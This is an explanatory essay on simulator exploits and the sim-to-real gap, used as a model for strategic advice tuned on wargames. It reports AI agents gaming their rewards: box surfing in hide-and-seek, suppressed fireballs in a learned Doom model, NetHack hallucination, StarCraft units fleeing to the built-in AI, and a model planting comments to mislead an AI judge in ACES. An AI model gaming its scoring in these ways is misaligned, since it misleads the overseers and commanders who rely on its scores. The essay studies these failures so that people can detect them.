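# Simulation exploits and sim-to-real failure in robotics as a model for strategic advice tuned on wargames

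## How simulators, wargames and tuned advice are related

A simulator is a model, usually a computer program, that calculates how some part of the world would respond to an action. Engineers train robots in simulators because one computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once, and a virtual robot that falls over needs no repairs. Armed forces similarly use wargames so that officers can lose a campaign on a map and learn from the loss. No model exactly matches what it represents, so behaviour that succeeds inside the model sometimes fails outside it. Roboticists call this drop in performance the sim-to-real gap. The same problem can now arise for military and strategic advice, because AI systems have begun to draft plans and developers have begun to score them in wargames.

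### Policy, reward and training

Suppose a robot arm has to push a block across a table and stop it on a painted mark. A camera supplies pictures of the table, and motors move the arm's joints. The policy is the rule that turns pictures into motor commands, such as pushing right if the block is left of the mark and pushing gently if it is nearly there. In modern robotics the policy is usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable settings, which are found by training. The engineer defines the reward, a number that the simulator computes at each step. In this example, it might rise as the block gets closer to the mark.

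Training proceeds by trial and error. At the start the settings are random and the arm flails. After each batch of attempts, the training program changes the settings so that movements which led to high reward become more likely. It repeats this, often millions of times, to raise one quantity:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over all the ways an attempt might go.

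The formula scores only what happens in the simulation. Suppose a bug in the contact calculation makes the simulated block jump onto the mark whenever the arm presses down too hard. Pressing too hard then earns reward, so training makes it more frequent. This is a simulator exploit, which is behaviour that scores well only because the simulator differs from what it represents. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting such errors, and that it may then endanger the robot and people nearby.

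A strategic plan with contingencies is also a policy, because it specifies what to do if the enemy blockades the port or an ally drops out.

### Wargames and adjudication

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as a scenario-based model of warfare in which events and the players' decisions shape each other. Two Prussian officers, von Reisswitz and his son, devised the modern form, called Kriegsspiel, in the 1820s. Such games can reveal concrete facts. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34 days.

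In a wargame, adjudication means deciding what happens after the players move. The handbook lists four methods. Suppose Red tries to land a brigade at a defended port. Under rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result. For example, the umpire might look up the force ratio in a table, roll a die and read off the losses. Under free adjudication, an experienced umpire considers both plans and decides. Semi-rigid adjudication starts with the table's result but lets the umpire change or overrule it. Under consensual adjudication, the players and umpires decide the result collectively. Turnitsa (2016) points out in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* that rigid methods are fast but cannot handle a move the rules do not cover, while free methods can handle any move but are slow and subject to the umpire's biases.

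A computer simulation can adjudicate an entire wargame, and language models now do some of the adjudicating. Three members of the US Army War College describe a game that used a language model in the college's journal, War Room (2026). Student teams fought over Taiwan for three days. The faculty gave both sides' written plans to the model, which looked for points where the plans conflicted and recommended an outcome. In large battles, the faculty decided who had won and the model estimated the losses, such as about 70 per cent of two amphibious brigades in a failed southern landing. The faculty had to correct facts the model had invented, and they adjusted some outcomes to suit the lesson.

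*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how consistently language models rule as umpires. Epstein took 378 player actions from nine scripted games about an AI security incident, kept every die roll fixed, and had the same AI judges rule on the actions again. A repeat run changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when a rulebook number anchored the judge, and 14 to 16 per cent when the judge set the difficulty alone. Total success counts can understate how many individual rulings change. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, yet the number of successful actions rose by only 8. Because Epstein measured only consistency, the results do not establish which rulings were right. They are a reason to distrust one plan's narrow win over another when an AI judge sets the difficulty alone, since a second run might reverse it.

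### Two routes to exercise-tuned advice

Exercise-tuned advice comes either from a system trained on wargame results or from choosing the candidate plan that did best in wargames.

In the training route, the wargame score is the reward and serves the same purpose as the distance to the painted mark. Training changes the system's settings to increase that reward. If a quirk of the rules makes early air strikes too effective, a preference for them can become part of the policy and later appear in advice about a crisis that nobody has wargamed.

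The selection route leaves the system unchanged. The system writes many plans, a wargame scores them, and the top plan goes to the commander. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes such a design, in which an AI wargaming simulation compares plans on probability of success, expected damage and reliability, and recommends the best. One method in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) samples eight candidates and returns the one with the highest quality score, with a simple wargame as a separate check. A design can also combine the routes, as in the closed loop described in *IFPV* (2026), where language models generate a plan and an adversarial simulation tests it and returns numerical results as feedback.

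Selection involves no training, but because it searches for the highest score, it still favours plans that the wargame happens to overrate. This effect is known as simulation optimization bias. The searches are also getting larger. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an article by a wargaming practitioner, notes that games with human players usually allow one or two runs, whereas AI makes it possible to run a scenario thousands of times.

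Many professional wargamers would object to both routes. The UK Ministry of Defence states that wargames are not predictive and recommends them for raising questions and insights. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, by Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar of the US Naval War College (2025), argues that a game's value lies in the players' discussions rather than the adjudicated result. On that view, anyone who maximizes the result is using the least trustworthy product of the exercise. The objection is a good one, and it applies more strongly to an automated training loop than to a staff officer, who can set aside an odd result in a wargame report. The loop feeds every score into the next adjustment unless somebody builds in a step to screen out odd results.

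### The gap and its four sources

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the gap for a policy π as

G(π) = (score in simulation) − (score in reality)

with the same measure in both places. If the arm stops the block on the mark in 95 of 100 simulated attempts and 60 of 100 real ones, G is 35 percentage points. Aljalbout and colleagues use the absolute difference, but the sign is worth keeping, because a positive G means that the simulator overrated the policy. For strategic advice the trouble starts with the second term. The real score of a plan for defending Taiwan does not exist unless there is a war, and even then only for the plan that the commander used.

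Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four parts of a decision problem: what the agent observes, what its actions do, how the world changes in response, and how the reward measures success. They wrote the scheme for robots and for AI agents that use software tools. Each part has a fairly direct counterpart in a wargame.

Simulators and wargames can both make observation unrealistically clean. Many simulators give a robot arm an ideal pinhole camera, perhaps with simple random noise, while lens flare, distortion and changing light affect a real camera. A wargame has the same flaw when it gives players a situation report in which every sighting is true and up to date. Good designers work against this. During the Second World War, the Royal Navy's tactical unit made players who stood in for escort commanders view the game through a screen that limited what they could see. But *How AI Will Change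 the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, as saying that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate."

Language models can be sensitive to this kind of change. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which models had to call software tools that expected English values. When requests were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese open-weight model, rose from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered a value in the wrong language. An adviser tuned on tidy scenario documents might similarly make more errors on real message traffic, though these tests did not involve military messages.

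The action source concerns the step between a command and its execution. Most simulators assume that a motor delivers the commanded force at once, but real motors lag, gears have play, and hidden filters in the controller alter the command. The equivalent assumption in a wargame is that units carry out orders exactly as given. A plan that needs three attacks to begin in the same hour may win every game but fail in war when one brigade gets its orders late. Clausewitz called such delays friction, and the people running a wargame can add them on purpose.

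Physical friction belongs under transition, the rule that determines what happens next. If the simulated table is more slippery than the real one, the arm learns to push too softly and the block stops short. A wargame's transition rule is its adjudication, and combat results are the nearest thing it has to a friction coefficient. Computer wargames often rely on the Lanchester equations, which date from the First World War. In their best-known form, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still fighting:

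dB/dt = −ρR and dR/dt = −βB

Blue wins if βB² is greater than ρR² at the start, where B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red units, β is the rate at which one Blue unit destroys Red units, and ρ is the rate at which one Red unit destroys Blue units. If Blue starts with 1,000 units and Red with 1,200, Blue wins with 200 units left when a Blue unit is 1.5 times as effective as a Red one, but Red wins with 200 left when it is 1.4 times as effective. Whether the advice is to fight therefore depends on a difference of about 7 per cent in one number, and Turnitsa calls these factors extremely difficult to get right.

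A wrong value of β is a parameter error, meaning that the simulator includes the quantity but has the wrong number for it. A structural error is a mistake in what the simulator represents or how its parts interact, and changing the numbers cannot fix it. Admiral Nimitz said after the war that players in games at the Naval War College had anticipated everything in the Pacific except the kamikaze attacks. That omission was a structural error, because adjusting the hit rate of ordinary bombing would not have added kamikaze attacks to the games.

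The enemy is also part of the transition rule, but the comparison with robotics is weaker here because an enemy looks for weaknesses in a policy and a block does not. The nearest case in Aljalbout and colleagues is a robot that works among people. Simulators reduce the people to simple agents with preset motions, and a policy can exploit the wrong assumptions. This is a side issue for most robots but central to strategy. Compton and colleagues warn that a computer model needs programmed behaviour for almost every enemy platform, and that commanders may end up changing real war plans to beat a contrived opponent. According to Losey, the Air Force intends to use the same AI tools to develop plans for both Blue and Red. Niewood himself added that adversaries may think differently. If the tools give both sides the same mistaken assumption, the game's results will not reveal it.

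Reward is the last point of comparison. A simulator can score the arm using perfect knowledge of every collision, which no real sensor provides, and the score may omit things the owner cares about, such as scratches on the table. In wargames, the reward is victory points or an umpire's verdict. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, warns that maximizing enemy casualties or captured territory risks repeating the old errors of attrition warfare. The problem was subtler in the Army War College game. The faculty gave the language model no criteria for judging the plans, and it assessed them on risk against decisiveness, the integration of different kinds of forces, and work with allies. These criteria are similar to the college's curriculum, so a system tuned on such verdicts could learn to write plans that read like good coursework.

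### Which sources matter most

For robots, Aljalbout and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to dynamics and perception, which correspond to transition and observation. They call physical contact a key contributor and add that a mismatch between simulated and real motors can dominate a robot's behaviour even when the rest of the simulation is accurate. Their assessment is qualitative and gives no percentages. Their survey says little about reward, presumably because it is fairly easy to check whether a robot has completed a task such as placing a block on a mark.

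That ordering probably does not hold for strategic advice. People disagree about what counts as winning a war, and the umpire who decides what happened often also decides who did well, so one bias can corrupt both transition and reward. Evidence from AI agents that use software tools is mixed. Liu and colleagues say the mismatch is often most severe in transition, but they also cite experiments in which changes to the reward did the most damage.

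A policy trained in an inaccurate simulator can still transfer well if it tolerates the differences, so roboticists do not wait for a perfect simulator. Their three main remedies are domain randomization, system identification and real-world fine-tuning. It is unclear which of these carry over to advice tuned on wargames, and under what conditions. An engineer can reset the block and run the real arm again in a minute, but a strategist has only a few past wars and some field exercises to test against, and the opponent may change its behaviour once it sees the plan.

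## Agents that exploit simulator errors: hide-and-seek and VizDoom

Simulator exploits are older than the large neural networks that now control robots. Sims (1994), in *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, bred simulated animals. Each creature was a set of connected blocks with joints driven by a small neural network. The program scored every creature, for example on how fast it swam, made altered copies of the best ones, and repeated this over many generations. This method differs from the training described earlier, but it also favours whatever raises the score.

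Some of the swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories, traces the speed to the way the simulator calculated motion. A simulator advances in small steps of time. Sims's simulator at first used the Euler method, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. In reality both change during the step, and the error is worse for fast movements. A frictionless weight on a spring shows how much worse. Its real energy stays constant, but each Euler step multiplies the energy by

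1 + ω²h²

where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4 per cent in energy every second. A weight that swings ten times a second has about fifty times its original energy after one second. Fast twitching therefore gave the swimmers free energy.

Sims's jumpers exploited a different fault, an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. Sims fixed both faults, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. He warned that simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures," a line Langdon quotes in a bibliography of genetic programming.

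One of Sims's best-known failures came from the scoring rather than the simulator. When the score was average speed over the ground, some creatures grew into tall, rigid towers and fell over. A real tower would fall too, so the physics was correct. Better physics would have stopped the twitching, but creatures could still have scored well by falling. Likewise, in a wargame, the simulator needs repair if a plan wins because ships never run out of fuel, but the scoring needs repair if a plan wins by seizing a worthless island that carries victory points.

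### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates how bodies move and collide. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. After that, the hiders earned 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. The agents received no reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

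The agents trained by playing against each other, so each side's progress gave the other a new problem. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began building forts by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. Ten million games later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building. The researchers expected no further strategies to emerge.

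At about 380 million games, the seekers began to surf on boxes. A seeker dragged a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the fort. A real person cannot do this, because someone who stands on a box and pulls it also pushes it equally hard the other way with their feet, so the box stays where it is. In the simulator, the move command applied an external force to the agent whether or not it was on the ground, and the grab command tied the agent to the box. A seeker on top of a box could therefore push itself along and take the box with it.

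In box surfing, the physics engine calculated the effect of that force as designed. The mistake lay in how the researchers had set up movement, though people often describe it as a bug in the engine. The hiders' best trick did depend on the engine. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later collection of surprising AI behaviour, reports that hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. This was possible because of MuJoCo's contact physics, which lets bodies overlap slightly and calculates a force that pushes them apart. In the corner, the ramp presumably sank so far into the wall that this force no longer kept it inside.

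Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists other exploits: seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, and hiders picked up a box and ran away with it for ever. The researchers addressed the second exploit by subtracting 10 points from agents that strayed too far.

Bowen Baker, one of the project's leaders, said in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* that box surfing surprised the team. The article presented it as innovative tool use. It was inventive, but surprise does not show whether a new tactic would work outside the simulator. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move so strange that some experts took it for an operator's error, and the move helped to win the game. AlphaGo had trained on the real rules of Go, so a move that won in training would also win in a match. The hide-and-seek agents had no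 such guarantee, and neither does a commander who receives an unorthodox plan with a high wargame score. The commander can only find out whether the plan is a real discovery or an exploit of the game by comparing the game's rules with the world.

The score is of little help in detecting such exploits. Baker and colleagues note that a team's reward does not necessarily change when it discovers a new skill. Their statistics showed only a slight rise in box movement when surfing began, so someone had to watch the games to see what the agents were doing.

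The exploit also changed how the hiders played. By about 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine, they had learned to lock every box before building their fort. This was a sensible defence against a threat that exists only in the simulator, but teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. Wargames that train both sides could likewise teach one side to waste resources on defending against impossible moves. If a quirk of the rules lets Red's submarines cross a minefield unharmed, Blue may learn to keep half its escorts at home. A reviewer who checked Blue's plan for impossible moves would find none, because only Red makes them.

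### A controller trained inside a copy of Doom

The hide-and-seek agents ran only in their simulator, so nobody could measure how well their tricks would work outside it. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) had a second environment to test in. They trained a controller inside an imitation of a level of the video game Doom and then put it into the actual game. Doom is also a simulation, but here it stands in for reality.

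The level, Take Cover, runs on VizDoom, a version of Doom made for AI research. Monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. Researchers count the level as solved when an agent averages more than 750 time steps over 100 attempts.

Ha and Schmidhuber built the imitation from recordings of the game, without programming its rules. They first recorded 10,000 rounds in which an agent moved at random, then trained one neural network to compress each picture of the game into 64 numbers. They trained a second network to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the agent would die, from the current numbers, the agent's move and a running memory of the game so far. Feeding the predictions back into the second network produces an imaginary game that can run without Doom.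 In this game, walls stopped the agent and fireballs flew across the room, but the network could not keep track of how many monsters there were.

The controller was much smaller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers. An evolutionary method tuned them to help the agent survive longer in the imaginary game. In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that, in some rounds, kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent's movements made it fade. Monsters in the actual game do not respond to movement this way.

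Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons. The second network had learned only from random play, so it predicted poorly in situations that random play rarely reaches, and a controller that searches for high scores will reach those situations. The controller also received the network's running memory as an input, like a player who can read the game program's internal state. This access made it easier to find movements that disturbed the predictions.

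Both conditions could occur in a wargame. An adjudication model trained on records of past exercises will be least reliable on moves that no officer has tried, and an optimizer can gain by trying them. The second condition would arise if the planner could read the adjudicator's working notes, or if the two were copies of the same language model.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the imaginary game less predictable. The second network gives a set of possible futures with a weight for each, and the program picks among them at random. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how random the choice is. In the usual method, the program raises each weight to the power 1/τ and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If the network gives "no fireball" a weight of 0.9 and "fireball" a weight of 0.1, the chance of a fireball is 10 per cent at a temperature of 1, about 16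 per cent at 1.30 and about one in 3.5 billion at 0.10.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each for 100 rounds in the actual game. The ± figures show how much scores varied between rounds, and the last column is the sim-to-real gap, G.

| Temperature | Score in the imitation | Score in the actual game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
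| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | none | 210 ± 108 | none |

Anyone who chose the controller with the highest simulated score would have picked the one that did worst in the actual game. It survived for nearly the full minute in the simulation, but in Doom it did no better than moving at random.

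In the top row, at a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Nearly every controller would have scored close to 2,100 without the fireball trick, so the search had no useful differences in score to learn from. This kind of failure may be more common in wargames than exploits like the fireball trick, and it is easy to miss. If Red never uses its missiles, almost any Blue plan will win, and the winning plan will contain no suspicious move for a reviewer to find.

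Higher temperatures brought the fireballs back and made the predictions harder for the controller to steer. At 1.15 the imitation was harder than Doom, so the controller did better in Doom than in training. At 1.30 the imitation was so erratic that the controller learned less, although its results in Doom were steadier. Ha and Schmidhuber describe this as a trade-off between realism and exploitability. A wargame designer could make a similar trade-off by giving Blue worse luck than the evidence supports.

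It is hard to know how much randomness to add. The middle column of the table doesn't show that 1.15 is the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber found that out by testing in the actual game. A strategist who added randomness to a wargame would be guessing at the right amount, because there is no war to test in.

### Why the winning score is too high

Even the 1,092 is probably a little too high. It is the best of five results that each depended partly on luck, and the best of several such results tends to have been lucky. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) formalize this effect, the simulation optimization bias mentioned earlier, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*.

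Suppose an engineer does not know the exact friction of a table or the exact delay in a motor. Each possible set of values, written ξ, defines one possible world. The score of policy θ in that world is J(θ, ξ), and its average over all possible worlds is J(θ), which is the policy's true worth as far as the simulator is concerned. The engineer cannot run every world, so they draw n of them at random, calculate each policy's average score in those n worlds, written Ĵₙ(θ), and keep the policy with the highest. The bias is

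E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

where "max" means the highest value over all policies and E is the average over all the samples of worlds the engineer might have drawn. In words, the expected maximum is at least as large as the maximum expectation.

In every sample, the winning score is at least as high as the score of any given policy θ, because θ was one of the candidates. The average winning score is therefore at least as high as the average score of θ, which is J(θ). This holds for every policy, including the best one, so the average winning score is at least max J(θ). It is strictly higher if some samples make the wrong policy look best.

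A small example shows the size of the effect. Plan A puts all the defenders at the northern port, and plan B puts them all at the southern port. If the enemy lands in the north (world 1), A scores 10 and B scores 0. If the enemy lands in the south (world 2), the scores are reversed. The two worlds are equally likely, so each plan has a true expected score of 5.

- **One sampled world.** Whichever world comes up, one of the plans scores 10 and wins. The winner's expected score is 10, twice what the plan is worth.
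- **Two sampled worlds.** Half the time both samples are the same world, and the winner averages 10. Half the time they differ, and both plans average 5. The expected winning score is 7.5.
- **Four sampled worlds.** All four match with probability 2/16, which gives the winner 10. They split three to one with probability 8/16, which gives 7.5, and two to two with probability 6/16, which gives 5. The expected winning score is 6.875.

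After 100 sampled worlds the expected winning score is about 5.4. Neither plan contains a trick. Selection alone inflated the score.

The two plans in this example are equally good, so the inflation causes only false confidence. It does more harm when a steadier plan is available. Suppose plan C splits the defenders and scores 6 in either world. C is the best of the three, but after one sampled world it always loses to a plan that scored 10. After two it loses half the time, and after four it loses 62.5 per cent of the time, because a plan that scores 10 in three of the four runs beats it. A few extra runs therefore do not always help, though after 100 C loses only about 3.5 per cent of the time. A staff that picks the winner of one or two runs will tend to pick risky plans.

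Muratore and colleagues show that the bias never grows as n increases. Any average over n + 1 worlds is also the average of the n + 1 smaller averages that leave out one world each. A single policy used for all of those smaller sets cannot score higher on average than the best policy chosen separately for each set. The expected best score with n + 1 worlds is therefore no higher than with n.

Adding more candidates has the opposite effect. Suppose eight plans are equally good, and the wargame's scores contain independent random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The winning plan's score will then be about 14 points too high on average. With 1,000 plans, it will be about 32 points too high. One of the planning systems described earlier uses eight candidates, and a faster computer could easily handle 1,000.

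A staff that runs thousands of automated wargames therefore makes the winning score more trustworthy if it tests the same few plans under many different conditions, but less trustworthy if it uses each run to try another plan. A report that a plan "came first in 10,000 simulated wars" could describe either procedure.

Muratore and colleagues also tested policies on two real machines, one that keeps a ball in the middle of a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Policies trained on a single version of the simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed in every pole trial and all but two of the ball trials. Most policies trained across many versions worked on the hardware. These results agree with the theory, but training across many versions also makes a policy more tolerant of change, so the experiment does not show how much of the failure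 came from selection bias alone.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

The simulation optimization bias compares the winning score with the best score attainable across the simulator's own family of worlds. If that family is wrong, the formula does not register it. The full gap for a winning policy θ has two parts:

G = [Ĵₙ(θ) − J(θ)] + [J(θ) − J_real(θ)]

The first bracketed term is sampling error, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The second is the difference between the simulator and reality, which more runs of the same simulator do not change. Here J_real(θ) is the score the policy would get in the real world.

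The example of the two ports shows what can go wrong in the second bracket. Suppose the real enemy would land in the north nine times out of ten. Plan A is then worth 9 and plan B is worth 1, but the simulator still scores both at 5. This is a parameter error, so better intelligence could supply the right probability, and the simulator would then rank the plans correctly.

Now suppose the enemy can mine both harbours instead of landing, and that both plans are then worth 2. The simulator has no mines, so a million runs would give each plan a score of almost exactly 5, which is very precise but wrong by 3. This is a structural error, like the missing kamikaze attacks in the Naval War College's games, and it will remain until someone thinks of mines and adds them.

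Box surfing came from a structural error. If the researchers had halved the force that moved the agents, the boxes would have travelled more slowly, but seekers could still have ridden them. The error that Sims's swimmers exploited is harder to classify, because changing a number, the length of the time step, would have reduced their free energy. It still belongs with the structural errors because the time step is part of the method of calculation. It is not a property of water or of swimmers, so no measurement of real swimming would have revealed the right value.

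Hide-and-seek also shows that varying the training worlds does not remove an error they all share. OpenAI changed the walls, the number of boxes and the starting positions from game to game. When the researchers reduced this variety, fewer strategies appeared. Agents trained without walls reached at most the fourth stage, and agents that also had a fixed layout reached only the second. Every layout had the same faulty movement rule, but box surfing appeared only in the more varied settings, because the variety gave the agents more reason to learn to use objects. Domain randomization, which varies the simulator during training, can protect a policy only against errors in the things it varies.

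An analyst cannot tell a structural error from no error using the simulator alone. The analyst can estimate how much of the winning plan's score was luck by scoring the plan again in newly drawn worlds. If the score falls from 80 to 65, about 15 points were probably luck. If it stays at 80, the plan may be excellent, or it may rely on something that is false in every run. A stable score therefore rules out only luck in the sample, though people often treat it as a reason to trust the plan.

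### Exploits in later systems

Sims's simulator was primitive by today's standards, but Dharna and colleagues argue that better engines and more capable AI have not ended the problem. Their collection contains 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented in first-hand accounts, from the work of more than 100 researchers. It appeared in 2026, but most of its cases involving large language models and similar systems date from about 2022 to 2024.

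The case nearest to a wargame comes from StarCraft II, a computer strategy game in which armies fight in real time. Researchers trained AI agents to control individual units in small battles. Rewards rose, but the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over the units, and it was fairly good at winning. The team had believed that the agents were learning to fight. Large military exercises often join several models, such as one for the air battle and one for the ground. A planner that searches hard enough may similarly find that units do unusually well when they cross from one model to the other.

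A case from NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game, suggests that stronger search finds faults that weaker search missed. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. In 2024 Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with rewards based on a language model's judgement of what counts as progress. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time, far more often than earlier systems, but it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould there and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes every monster change its appearance at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the scoring program counted that as success. Previous algorithms had played in the same environment without finding this exploit. The researchers suspected that their better guidance had led the agent to rarer parts of the game. If they are right, a wargame in which officers have found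 no loopholes in twenty years of play may still contain several that an optimizer would find.

Language models acting as judges also have faults. In a 2024 system called ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments at the top of its code claiming that the puzzle needed advanced skills, and the second copied those claims even when the code was trivial. The researchers solved this by hiding the comments from the second model. This fix would be difficult to copy in a wargame where a language model judges written plans, because a plan is mostly a description of what its author expects to happen.

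Some of the collection's cases are not simulator exploits. In one, an AI controller for a fusion reactor held the plasma steady on the real machine, but it used magnetic coils meant for another purpose and strained the equipment so much that the physicists asked the team not to use that method again. The behaviour worked in reality, so there was no sim-to-real gap in the score, but the score included no penalty for damaging the reactor. A plan that won a war but ruined an alliance would be the same kind of failure.

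Researchers remember and submit the surprising runs, and nobody counts the runs in which nothing odd happened, so the collection's 26 stories cannot show how often an optimizer exploits its simulator or whether the rate is rising. Dharna and colleagues call the behaviour commonplace, and the range of systems involved makes that believable. The stories do show that the problem persisted despite better physics engines and models trained on human knowledge.

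In most of these stories the researchers noticed the exploit and fixed it. OpenAI says agents quite often find unintended ways to use the environments people build, and treats this as a normal part of building one. Repairs do not always work. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and supplied a trusted model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they then gave up on the collaboration.

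The physicists could see at once that the answers were absurd, because atoms do not sit on top of one another. Military experts could as easily spot the error in a plan that needs ships to sail without fuel. They would have much more trouble with a plan that works only because the simulated enemy surrenders after losing a third of its force. Experts disagree about when real enemies surrender, so a wrong threshold would look like an ordinary assumption.

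## AI commanders trained in Army battle simulators

Some exploits in military simulators are easy to recognize. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich et al., 2021) describes how researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory trained AI commanders for a simulated ground battle and found one sending armoured vehicles across impassable terrain. The paper also reports an apparent success, a trained commander that lost about a tenth as many units as one following military doctrine. The study did not test that commander outside the simulator.

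### One battle in two simulators

The battle was TigerClaw, a scenario in which a Blue brigade attacks across a wadi, a desert river valley that vehicles can cross at only a few points. Blue has to reach the far side, defeat the Red force and control certain places on the map. Goecks and colleagues needed a simulator that could run faster than real time, run in many copies at once and take orders from an outside program, and they also wanted realistic combat. They found none that did all of this, so they adapted two programs.

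One simulator was the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers drew a map that loosely matched the real area and gave the game's science-fiction units military symbols, speeds and weapon ranges. They took the ranges from public sources and the speeds from the scenario's written orders. They had to estimate how much damage each unit could inflict and survive, and they aimed for values that would challenge both sides. This is good practice in game design, but values chosen to produce an even fight cannot show whether the real fight would be even. These estimates play the same role as β and ρ in the Lanchester equations, where a difference of about 7 per cent reversed the winner in the earlier example.

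The other program was OpSim, a planning tool that connects to software used in Army command posts. It can rank Blue's plans on measures such as casualties, fuel and ammunition. The AI commander uses 17 kinds of information, including a unit's location, its damage and the enemies it has detected. It chooses among 12 simple actions, such as moving forward, halting or calling for fire support.

The two versions used different rewards:

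| Event | StarCraft II | OpSim |
|---|---|---|
| Red unit destroyed | +10 | +1 |
| Blue unit destroyed | −10 | −1 |
| Red unit damaged | none | +0.5 |
| Blue unit damaged | none | −0.5 |
| Progress | +10 for crossing the wadi, −10 for retreating across it | −0.01 per kilometre from the goal, at every step |

Neither reward distinguishes a tank company from a mortar section. The OpSim reward also penalizes delay. A unit 10 kilometres from its goal loses 0.1 points per step, so waiting ten steps carries the same penalty as losing a Blue unit, and a commander can score higher by giving up a company to save time. Goecks and colleagues warn that trained commanders will sacrifice units if this raises the final score, and that the penalty for losses is hard to balance against the other goals.

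In the StarCraft version, the AI commander trained on 8,000 battles against the game's built-in opponent. Over 100 test battles, it scored slightly better than a human player and lost fewer units. The human comparison was weak because only one person played, for ten battles.

### The casualty figures and the exploit

The OpSim commander trained on 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours. One TigerClaw battle takes about eight hours in real time, so 212,000 full-length battles fought back to back would take more than 190 years. The researchers kept the version of the policy with the highest average reward, ran it through 100 battles, and compared it with a doctrine-based commander, a set of rules written by military experts.

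| Average per battle | Doctrine-based commander | Trained commander |
|---|---|---|
| Blue units lost | about 4 | 0.4 |
| Red units lost | 5.4 | 8.4 |

The doctrine-based commander destroyed about 1.4 Red units for each Blue unit it lost, and the trained commander destroyed 21. It did this by fighting only with its most lethal companies, which had Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and keeping vulnerable units away from the enemy.

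Keeping the highest-scoring version can introduce simulation optimization bias, but running that version again in 100 battles should remove most of the luck from the casualty figures. The figures are therefore reasonable evidence of how the commander performs in OpSim. They do not measure the other part of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between OpSim and a real battle.

Goecks and colleagues report that in early experiments, a simulator fault let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain, and the agent exploited it. They do not specify which of the two simulators had the fault, or whether the terrain was the wadi. They add that people often miss such behaviour during training and discover it only when they carefully examine what the trained policy does.

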